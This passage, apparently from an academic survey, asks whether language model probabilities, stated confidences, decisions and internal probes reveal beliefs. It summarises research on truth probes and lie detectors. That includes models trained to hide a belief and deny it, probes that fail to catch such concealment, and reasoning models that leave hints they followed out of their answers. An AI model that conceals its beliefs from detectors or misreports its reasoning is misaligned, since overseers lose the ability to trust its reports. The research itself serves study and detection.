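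| Credences in p and not-p | Brier score if p is true | Brier score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 and 0.40 | 0.2384 | 0.8784 |
| 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.2312 | 0.8712 |

The coherent pair scores better whatever the facts are. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better in this way, so anything that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent.

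Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model generally does not aim at the truth, because its internal states function correctly if they help predict text, including false and contradictory text. On their view, such a model has no beliefs, but post-training that rewards truthful answers may produce some. The formula gives a number for both kinds of model, so getting a number is not evidence that the model has a belief. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict the definition to beliefs that a model reveals in its answers. If a model has learned to lie, the formula measures what it is inclined to claim.

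### Three things a probability could be estimating

Even if we could match words to propositions perfectly, it would still be unclear what the probability is an estimate of. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) distinguishes three possible targets, using the example of a biased coin. The coin lands on heads 60 percent of the time, and the question is how much probability a model should give to "heads".

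| Target | Correct probability of "heads" |
|---|---|
| How people write about coins | 0.80, if 80 percent of such texts mention heads |
| How the coin falls | 0.60 |
| Which answer is best | 1.00 |

The last value follows from the best strategy for guessing. Someone who always guesses heads is right 60 percent of the time, while someone who guesses heads 60 percent of the time, to match the coin, is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. A model that gives the best answer should therefore put all its probability on heads, although its credence in heads should be 0.60.

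Pretraining teaches a language model to predict what people write. The probabilities it learns would match how often things happen only if people reported everything faithfully, and they don't. For example, Wagner and Abend cite a finding by Paik and colleagues (2021) that language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

Post-training moves the probabilities towards the best answer. It usually stops short of certainty, because developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. In an idealised case we can calculate how far the probabilities move. Suppose the model starts with the coin's true odds, a correct guess earns a reward of 1, and the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the earlier model. The best trade-off is then

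log-odds of "heads" = ln(0.6/0.4) + (0.6 − 0.4)/β.

With β = 0.1, the log-odds are 2.4, and the probability of "heads" rises from 0.60 to 0.92. For a coin that lands on heads 70 percent of the time, it rises to 0.99. Both probabilities are far too high as degrees of belief, but they are still in the right order. If real post-training worked like this, token probabilities would be useless as credences but could still be used to rank propositions by how likely they are to be true.

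Researchers often find that post-trained models are overconfident, meaning that they give an answer a higher probability than its chance of being right. Wagner and Abend call this a category error because the two numbers were never supposed to be equal. They raise the same objection to Hu and Levy's comparison between measuring a model's probabilities directly and asking the model. The probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" should roughly match how often "are" follows those words in text, but a model asked for the most likely next word should give "are" a probability near 1, so the two probabilities should differ.

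### Coins, dice and cards

Games of chance make the difference easy to see because the right probabilities are known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten requests, such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", and told them to reply only with the result. They repeated the requests with words like "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. They sampled each version five times and recorded the probability of each answer.

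| Request | True chance of each outcome | GPT-4.1, plain and with "fair" or "at random" | DeepSeek, plain and with "fair" or "at random" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.50 | 1.00 and 0.999 | 1.00 and 0.998 |
| Die | 0.167 | 0.96 and 0.92 | 0.30 and 0.59 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.40 and 0.13 | 0.60 and 0.99 |

Every answer was a possible outcome, counting partial answers such as a bingo number without its letter. But GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both answered "heads" for every coin flip and four for every die roll. Asking for a random card made GPT-4.1's choice less predictable, while DeepSeek then chose the seven of hearts in all five samples. In follow-up conversations, both models could state the correct odds.

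The probabilities recorded for DeepSeek are probably not the ones from which its answers were drawn. If the probability of a four was about 0.30 in one set of samples and 0.59 in the other, the chance of ten fours out of ten was below one in a thousand. The GPT-4.1 figures don't have this problem, since ten fours are quite likely at 0.96 and 0.92.

Toney-Wails and Wails interpret the mismatch as a failure of calibration and warn against using such models for simulations or randomised trials. The warning is sound, because a program that always returns heads can't replace a coin toss. But the mismatch doesn't show that the models have mistaken beliefs about coins. "Flip a coin" is a request for an outcome, and "heads" is a good reply to it. A person who always says "heads" when asked to call a coin may still know that the odds are even.

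The experiment therefore rules out reading a credence from the probability that a model names an outcome. It doesn't directly test the bridge principles, which use yes-or-no questions, but the same difficulty would arise there. For example, the best one-word answer to "Will this fair die land on four?" is "No", which is right five times out of six. If a model puts 0.99 on "No" for each of the six faces, its normalised credences add up to 0.06, although one face must come up. The same model could still answer correctly that each face has a one-in-six chance.

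### When token probabilities are calibrated

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models of the time could be close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. This would be surprising if token probabilities only reflected how people write.

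Good calibration on exam questions is less surprising given that the答案 keys that usually follow them in the training data are nearly always right, so predicting the text usually means predicting the correct answer. Pretraining also penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, which discourages overconfidence. Suppose that among questions a model cannot tell apart, the answer is A in 70 percent of cases and B in the rest. Giving A a probability of 0.70 produces an average loss of 0.61 nats per question, while giving it 0.99 produces 1.39. The model minimises its loss by matching its probabilities to how often each answer is correct. Wagner and Abend allow for this case when they say that pretraining can recover the probabilities of events from faithful reports of observed outcomes.

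The same reasoning suggests why post-training might harm calibration. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the model does best by always choosing A. Wagner and Abend, summarizing studies that treat output probabilities as confidence, report that calibration is generally poor and that instruction tuning (further training on examples of following instructions) makes it worse. They include Kadavath and colleagues in this summary, which is too sweeping because calibration depends on the kind of question and the stage of training.

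Calibration on exams also doesn't guarantee calibration elsewhere. Lovering and colleagues (2025) gave models from the Mistral, Yi, Gemma and GPT-4 families word problems, such as drawing a marble from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue ones. According to Toney-Wails and Wails, the probabilities of "red" and "blue" were sensitive to the prompt and did not match the proportions in the problem. A researcher therefore has to check calibration on the model, kind of question and prompt format being studied before using token probabilities as confidence scores.

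Good calibration would make the probabilities useful, but it wouldn't make them credences. As Keeling and Street note, citing Lin and colleagues (2022), a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Calibration is also a property of a set of answers. If a model is calibrated, claims it gives a probability near 0.72 are true about 72 percent of the time, but it doesn't follow that 0.72 is the model's degree of belief in any one of them. Poor calibration doesn't rule out belief either, since people often hold overconfident beliefs.

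### Probabilities stated in the answer

Wagner and Abend's remedy is to have the model write the probability as part of its answer, which they call second-order prediction. For the biased coin, the best answer to "What is the probability of heads?" is "60 percent". The best answer then states the event's probability instead of conflicting with it, so a model can answer well without exaggerating. The paper's abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 calls this "the only theoretically sound method". The claim is weaker in the May 2026 preprint, whose abstract calls it "a theoretically sound method" and whose introduction makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator.

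The careful version is easier to defend because, by Wagner and Abend's own analysis, token probabilities are also sound when the training text reports outcomes faithfully. A sound probability can still be inaccurate, and Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, though they cite a finding by Tian and colleagues (2023) that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities. They argue that more training can improve a stated probability, whereas training for correct answers pushes a token probability further from the event's probability.

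Their argument concerns how to estimate events in the world. Someone who wants to know the model's own credence has additional problems. A stated probability is sampled text, so if a model writes "70%" in half of its replies, "80%" in 30% and "60%" in 20%, a single reply may give any of these numbers. Keeling and Street think that the distribution of many replies might indicate a credence, provided the researcher samples at a temperature of 1 and doesn't cut off improbable tokens. But they know of no mechanism that would ensure this. The model may only have learned which numbers people tend to write in such sentences.

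### Comparing stated beliefs with decisions

If the probability a model states is more than a plausible way to complete the sentence, it should also explain what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They describe a patient, ask the model for the probability of an illness, and ask it in a separate conversation to make a decision about the same patient. Because the conversations are separate, the model cannot simply fit its decision to a number it has already written. The researchers also know whether the patient is ill, but the model does not.

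They then check two conditions. One is that the decision and the illness are independent given the stated probability, meaning that the decision reflects no information about the illness beyond that probability. Suppose a model states 0.30 for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill, and diagnoses the illness in 40 of them. If the condition holds, about 12 of those 40 should be ill, the same 30 percent as in the whole group. If 24 of the 40 are ill, the model's decisions reflect information about the illness that its stated probabilities leave out.

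Independence isn't enough, because a model that states random numbers and makes random decisions would also satisfy it. Yamin and colleagues therefore require that decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With several possible actions this needs a precise definition. Let qₐ(p) be the probability of action a when the model states p, and let dₐ be how much more valuable that action is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Then the sum

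Σ qₐ(p) dₐ

must not fall as p rises. The researchers don't assume any values for dₐ. They search for values that satisfy the condition, and the model fails only if there are none.

Both conditions follow from a broad theory of choice in which an agent picks the probabilities q of its actions to maximise expected utility minus a penalty C(q), where C is convex. The penalty allows for noise, caution or a tendency to stay close to a default policy. If C is the negative entropy, for example, the agent chooses by a softmax over expected utilities. Yamin and colleagues prove that, if the requirements on C are relaxed slightly, the two conditions hold exactly when some agent of this kind could have the stated probabilities as its beliefs and produce the same data.

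Researchers tested four models on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. To see how much information the stated probabilities left out, they predicted the illness first from the model's stated probability alone and then from that probability and the model's decision together.

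| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision (95% interval) | Tasks where decisions clearly shifted consistently with the stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 of 4 |

A formal test rejected independence in all 16 combinations of model and task. But the test relies on an estimate of mutual information, which can be too high for the same reason an estimated divergence can. The reduction in prediction error is easier to interpret, and for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 it was small on average. It was largest for heart disease, where it averaged 16.3 percent across the four models. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated the condition on direction. In the six remaining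 combinations, the data were compatible with the condition but did not show a clear shift.

The researchers also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reports. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did between repetitions of the same prompt, while Llama 4 Scout's changed considerably more. All the models also had trouble with the law of total probability. For example, if 40 percent of patients are over 50 and have a 30 percent risk, and the rest have a 10 percent risk, the overall risk must be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 18 percent. The models' stated probabilities typically broke this law by much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the real data. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here, so stating probabilities that fit one's decisions and stating probabilities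 that obey the laws of probability appear to be separate abilities.

### Why decisions are better evidence than one probability

A model may assign a probability of 0.72 to "Yes" for many reasons. The word may be common after questions of that form, or post-training may have rewarded agreeable answers. Neither explanation helps predict which diagnosis the model will choose in a separate conversation where the word "Yes" never appears. A credence would help, because credences combine with preferences to guide many different choices. The more of these choices we can explain with the same number, the harder it is to attribute the number to a habit of wording.

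Yamin and colleagues describe passing the test as closer to failing to falsify a belief report than to confirming one, and they point out that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass. A model might also have learned two separate skills from medical texts, one for stating risks and one for making diagnoses. Since both skills respond to the same symptoms, the stated risks and the diagnoses would agree even if no single state produced both.

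The test also can't determine the exact value of a credence, such as whether it is 0.72 or 0.86. With two possible states, such as ill and healthy, both conditions depend only on the order of the probabilities. If a model halved or squared every probability it stated, its result would not change. As we would expect, then, recalibrating the stated probabilities did not restore independence in the experiment. The test can also use credences from a bridge principle in place of stated probabilities, and it could give us a reason to prefer one principle over another if they rank propositions differently.

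Fixing the scale requires decisions with known stakes. If missing an illness is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of illness exceeds 0.20. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. A researcher could state these stakes in the prompt, vary them, and check whether the model begins to treat at the corresponding probability. This assumes that the model adopts the stated stakes as its own, which Yamin and colleagues avoid assuming because it is hard to justify for a language model. Varying the stakes partly tests the assumption, because if it holds, the threshold should change with the stakes while the probability that the model states for a given patient should not.

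## Testing whether the probabilities track truth

A model's decisions can fit its stated probabilities even if those probabilities have little to do with the facts. A model's probability of affirming a proposition tracks the truth if it would be high if the proposition were true and the model had evidence of this, and low if the proposition were false and the model had evidence of that. The definition includes evidence because no system can respond to a fact that has left no trace in its input or training.

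High accuracy on a test set doesn't establish that a model's probabilities track the truth. Suppose a model always names a country's largest city as its capital. It would be right about France, Japan and Egypt but wrong about Australia and Turkey. It could score well if most countries on the test were like the first three. But if Japan moved its capital to Kyoto, the model would still answer "Tokyo", even when given news of the move. Another model, trained before the move, would also answer "Tokyo" at first, but it would be tracking the truth if its answer changed to "Kyoto" when it was given the news.

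### What goes together with truth in text

In most text, true statements also tend to have other properties, and a model's probabilities may track those properties instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that test sets make this problem worse. Researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence, and these are usually also easy to verify, widely believed and in line with textbooks. On such a set, a method that detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed scores as well as one that detects whether it is true.

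Five properties matter most for output probabilities, and each needs its own control:

| Property | How it can pass for truth | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Writers mention some facts far more often than others | Pair each true statement with a false one in equally common words |
| Fluency | A true statement may be clumsy and a false one idiomatic | Use the same sentence frame for both, in several versions |
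| Popularity | Many widely held beliefs are true | Add popular misconceptions and little-known truths |
| Agreement with the user | Users are often right | Keep the user and the question the same, and switch the answer the user favours |
| Persona | Reliable characters mostly assert truths | Ask the same question of a reliable character and a dishonest one |

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built data of this kind for the last two properties. To vary agreement, they asked a model science questions, first without any context and then with a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They paired cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own, with the same biography and question in both. To vary the persona, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true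 statement went against what the user expected.

Personas may also explain how a model separates true from false statements. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that a model might learn to recognise the kind of writer who tends to be truthful. It could then do well on many topics without a robust concept of truth, but the hypothesis predicts that it would fail in contexts where its training text contained no truthful statements.

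### Truth against frequency

An invented example shows how much an unmatched comparison can mislead. Take the true statement "Whales are mammals" and the false statement "Whales are fish", and then express each of them in rare technical vocabulary. Suppose a model gives the four sentences these log-probabilities, in nats:

| | Common wording | Rare wording |
|---|---|---|
| True | −8 | −14 |
| False | −9 | −15 |

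In either wording, the true statement is 1 nat ahead of the false one, or 2.7 times as probable. Common wording adds 6 nats, a factor of about 400. If a researcher compares the false statement in common words with the true one in rare words, the false statement is ahead by 5 nats, or about 148 to 1. The opposite mismatch puts the true statement ahead by 7 nats and makes the model look far better than it is.

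Asking "Is it true that whales are fish?" and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" removes much of the wording effect, because the possible answers are the same for every statement. But any general tendency to say "Yes" then affects the result, so the researcher should also ask about the negated statement.

Even with matched wording, the remaining 1 nat may not come from truth. More people may write that whales are mammals than that they are fish. To check this, the researcher needs pairs in which the false claim is more popular. If the true claim's log-probability is 1 nat higher than the false claim's where most people know the facts, but 1 nat lower where most people hold a misconception, the probabilities follow popular opinion.

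### When outputs and internal states disagree

Because so many things affect a model's outputs, researchers have also looked for truth inside the model with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from the model's internal activations. By 2023, several studies had found that probes classified statements as true or false slightly more accurately than the models' own answers did. Some researchers concluded that models "know" the truth and say something else.

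*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) tested this interpretation on two early base models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). For each item, it compared the model's output probabilities for the two possible answers with the prediction of a linear probe on the last layer. It also tried a weighted average of the output probabilities and the probe's prediction.

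| Accuracy, percent | Outputs | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

They sorted the disagreements into three classes. In *confabulation*, the output is confidently wrong while the probe is uncertain. In *heterogeneity*, outputs and probes do well on different questions, so averaging them can help. In what earlier work had called *deception*, both are confident but only the probe is right.

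Most disagreements fell into the first two classes. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also had many probe errors. The outputs on CREAK were barely better than guessing, so the models may have handled the question format poorly. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment and suspected that better prompts would change the results, especially on CREAK.

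The probes also had an advantage in the comparison because they learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its outputs became more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ (by 6.9 percent) and CREAK (by 4.0 percent), but not on BoolQ.

Even a confident disagreement doesn't show that a model is lying. Liu and colleagues call such disagreement necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. Human deception also involves a view of what the other person believes, and Liu and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models they studied.

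Another problem with treating the probe's output as the model's belief is that researchers train the probe to match the correct labels, so it may use information in the model in a way that the model itself doesn't. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the opinions he uses to make his own investments.

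### Probes that fail under negation

Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes could fail after a change as simple as negation. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) on LLaMA 30B, an older base model from Meta. After training on statements about other topics, the probes classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific statements correctly. When such statements were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18 percent, so these probes did respond to it, but not reliably in the right direction. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 percent.

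Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed another method, which needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation scores that add up to 1, and it penalises scores near 0.5. In Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction, the probes met these requirements almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. The probe at the last layer had apparently learned to detect the word "not", since its average score was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one.

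Better training might prevent this error, but consistency alone can't distinguish truth from other properties. For any statement, the probability that it is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1. The same holds with any other property in place of "commonly believed".

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) includes a control that replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in pairs of harmful and harmless claims. If a probe responds to the meaning of the negation, its scores should become less consistent after this replacement. The scores did become less consistent in models that had separated the original claims well, but not in the others.

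### What newer probes and lie detectors have established

Probes now handle negation better than they did in 2023. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes scored nearly 0 on negated statements, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe handled negation well. The difference between layers doesn't explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers. The two studies also differ in model, data and type of probe.

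Probes still do worse on harder statements. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Results also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct instead of just presenting it, the direction that separated true from false became almost orthogonal to the earlier one for simple facts. They also cite Schouten and colleagues (2025), who found that a premise placed before a statement can change how a probe classifies it. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), superficial changes in presentation weaken these representations even when the model usually answers correctly.

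Ying and colleagues found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct transferred well between five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. The probes did little better than chance, at about 0.55, on answers given to please the user and on statements by a character who was supposed to be dishonest. For the dishonest character, a true statement counted as the lie, so 0.55 fits neither a probe that detected only truth, which would have scored near 0, nor one that detected only what the user expected, which would have scored near 1. One probe trained on all the data did well everywhere, so the information was available, but training on ordinary facts alone hadn't produced a probe that detected it.

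A probe may also detect how plausible a statement sounds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises this concern about falsehoods that people believed in an earlier era. It reports that the direction separating these from other falsehoods is nearly orthogonal to the truth direction, which suggests that the model represents the two properties at least partly separately.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a clearer example of how outputs and probes can disagree without any lie. Laubrock compared probes with answers to negated statements about cities and countries, using d′. This measures how far apart the scores for true and false statements are, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means no separation, and a negative d′ means false statements scored higher than true ones.

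| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after training on example dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, although probes could separate true from false perfectly. A probe trained on simple statements labeled true negated statements as false and false ones as true, as if it responded only to whether the city and country belong together. The models' answers may have followed the same association, although Laubrock didn't test this item by item. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 answered correctly, so this isn't a general defect of base models. The data for OLMo 2 and Apertus's later training included thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, which may have taught the models to use information they already had.

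A related experiment shows how narrow such learning can be. Laubrock trained OLMo 2 on 2,000 correctly labelled examples of news texts by people and by AI. On news texts it had not seen, d′ for its answers was 4.28, compared with −0.30 after similar training without those examples. On short chat messages, d′ was −0.58, so the model had learned features that helped identify the author in news but tended to indicate the wrong one in chats.

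Lie detectors raise the question of what the model believed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four of them at the UK's AI Security Institute. One was a classifier that uses the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in answers to follow-up questions. Two were probes, and the fourth was another model that read the written reasoning. All four worked fairly well on models prompted to lie, and did better on more capable models.

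The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. For example, one used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning stated both the belief and the plan to deny it. On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the classifier and the probes fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

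Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They also found little evidence that seven existing families of models trained to deceive really held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might only have learned to produce the sentence. Earlier results on such models, good or bad, are therefore hard to interpret. Checking what a model believes before testing a detector on it helps, but that check is also a kind of lie detection, so it favours lies that can be detected in some way.

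### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether an internal representation counts as belief-like. A model can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and outputs alone can test only some of them.

| Standard | What it requires of the representation | What outputs alone can test |
|---|---|---|
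| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Whether the answers are right |
| Coherence | It respects logic and stays the same when the wording changes | Whether the answers do so |
| Uniformity | The same method reads it on every subject | Whether answers are equally accurate and coherent on every subject |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Only whether separate answers and decisions fit together |

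Accuracy can be measured only on settled questions, so nobody can score a model's answers about free will. Coherence can be tested on unsettled questions too. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't give both "even" and "odd" a probability of 0.90. It should also give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same probability.

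Outputs can't fully test uniformity because different internal processes might give equally good answers about cities and numbers. To test use, a researcher has to change the representation and check whether the output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain should recommend something else if the researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. A representation may pass the other tests and fail this one. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along the truth direction shared by all their kinds of data, the model performed slightly worse. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of data increased its confidence in correct answers.

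Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside models partly because behaviour offered so little evidence in 2024. A model couldn't collect on a bet, for instance. Yamin and colleagues, among others, have since added evidence by comparing models' stated probabilities with their separate decisions.

### Changing the evidence

None of the four standards specifies how a belief should change when new information arrives. Herrmann and Levinstein leave this open, although they note that models may update temporarily on information in a prompt. How a belief responds to new information is the central test of truth-tracking, because the definition concerns what would happen if the evidence were different.

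Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01 when asked whether Hobart is the capital of Australia. The researcher then adds an announcement that the Australian government has moved the capital from Canberra to Hobart, and the probability rises to 0.95, an increase of 7.5 nats in log-odds. The frequency and fluency of the question's words can't explain the change, because the question is the same.

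The model may have updated its belief, at least for this conversation. It may instead be complying, which means giving the answer that the user seems to want. Or it may be copying a name that appears in the prompt. Further prompts can separate these explanations:

| Change to the prompt | Updated belief | Compliance | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a new ambassador should look for a house in Tasmania | yes | yes | no |
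| Add that the government has withdrawn the announcement | Canberra | Canberra | Hobart |
| Keep the announcement, and add that the user hopes nothing has changed | Hobart | Canberra | Hobart |
| Put the story on a satirical website, and add that the user hopes it is true | Canberra | Hobart | Hobart |

Hobart is in Tasmania, so the first question tests a consequence of the announcement without repeating any name from it. The last two rows set the quality of the evidence against the user's wishes. A real model will probably show a mixture, so the researcher should report how far each change moves the log-odds. The researcher should also ask which city the announcement names, because a model that can't answer this hasn't processed the new information.

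The size of the shift is informative too. Suppose a source reports such a move 90 percent of the time when one happens and 0.1 percent of the time when none does. By Bayes' rule, its report should raise the log-odds by ln 900, or 6.8 nats, which takes a probability of 0.01 to 0.90. If the source instead reports a move 10 percent of the time when none happens, the probability should rise only to 0.08. A model whose probabilities barely change after a report from a weak source may therefore be tracking the truth better than one that assigns a high probability to every reported claim.

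Laubrock made this kind of comparison by telling models what share of a set of texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 50 to 80 percent, for example, should add ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to the log-odds that a given text came from an AI. Base models shifted their log-odds by less than the required amount, and most post-trained models shifted theirs by more.

Written reasoning can help show whether a model has changed its belief or is only complying, but it is often missing from the answer that users see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 55.4 percent of the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint, words related to it appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8 percent, they appeared in neither. These figures come from matching keywords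 such as "source" and "pattern", which can occur for other reasons. A model that mentions the professor also may not be merely complying, since an expert's opinion is evidence.

Sustained pretence is the hardest explanation to exclude. A model that treats the announcement as the start of a story could work out every consequence, including the house in Tasmania. The researcher can add that the user is about to post a real letter to the Australian parliament, but this sentence could also be part of the story. Levinstein and Herrmann wrote in 2023 that no prompt lets a researcher step outside the model's "language game".

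Changing the training data instead of the prompt avoids part of this problem, because the prompt then doesn't have to announce anything the model could play along with. *Social Priors* (2026) uses models trained to accept one of four invented worlds and reject the other three. To check whether a probe's truth score follows truth or only topic, the researchers negate the claims. If it follows truth, the score should fall for the model's own world and rise for the other three. The same check works for output probabilities, because a model that has only learned which topics belong to its world would answer "Yes" to both a claim about that world and its negation.

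## What outputs leave undetermined and what to measure in addition

A model that keeps up a pretence perfectly gives the same answers as one that believes what it says, so researchers can't tell them apart by comparing answers. They can also miss much simpler differences. Sometimes they only have to read more of the output to find these, but two systems could also give the same outputs after every prompt and still work differently inside.

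### A difference that the first token hides

Suppose a model begins its reply to either of two prompts with x or y, each with probability 0.50. After prompt A it then repeats the first token, giving "xx" or "yy". After prompt B it adds the other token, giving "xy" or "yx". The first-token distributions are identical, so their divergence is zero. But the two prompts have no replies in common, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions over whole replies is ln 2, the largest possible value, and the KL divergence is infinite.

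Sampling may not reveal the difference either. If the researcher counts the tokens at each position separately, x and y each make up half of the second tokens after both prompts. Counting whole replies would show the difference, and so would appending the same first token to both prompts and reading the distribution over the second.

A model's predictions could also match for a hundred tokens and differ only after that. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that in a real transformer the first-token divergence would almost never be exactly zero, but it could easily be smaller than the divergence that a paraphrase causes.

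Training on next-token prediction favours models that keep such distinctions, because those that don't affect the next token may affect a later one. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that the random bit comes next, followed by 0. An observer who has seen only "10" can't tell which digit was random. Both observers should give 0 and 1 equal probability as the next token, but their predictions for the next two tokens have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.45 nats. The paper calls the observer's probabilities for where the process is in its cycle a belief state, a technical term that doesn't imply belief in the ordinary sense.

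To test whether transformers represent these states differently, the researchers trained one on a process that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. An ideal observer of this process moves between 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the belief states. The distances between pairs of states recovered by this map agreed closely with the true distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and much less with the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

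The map worked only when it used the activations of all layers together. The final layer, where the model computes its output, did not represent the belief states well, so a probe of that layer alone would have missed most of what the output probabilities miss.

These were very small systems, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformer uses the belief states to update its predictions. Their result shows that a model can carry such information when its next-token probabilities don't reveal it, but not how much of it a large language model carries.

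### Equal outputs from different machinery

Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly. So good predictions don't determine how a network represents the information it needs to make them.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour and store the list in a machine. When the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and returns its next line. The machine would converse as well as a person, but in his view it would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking when they made the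 list.

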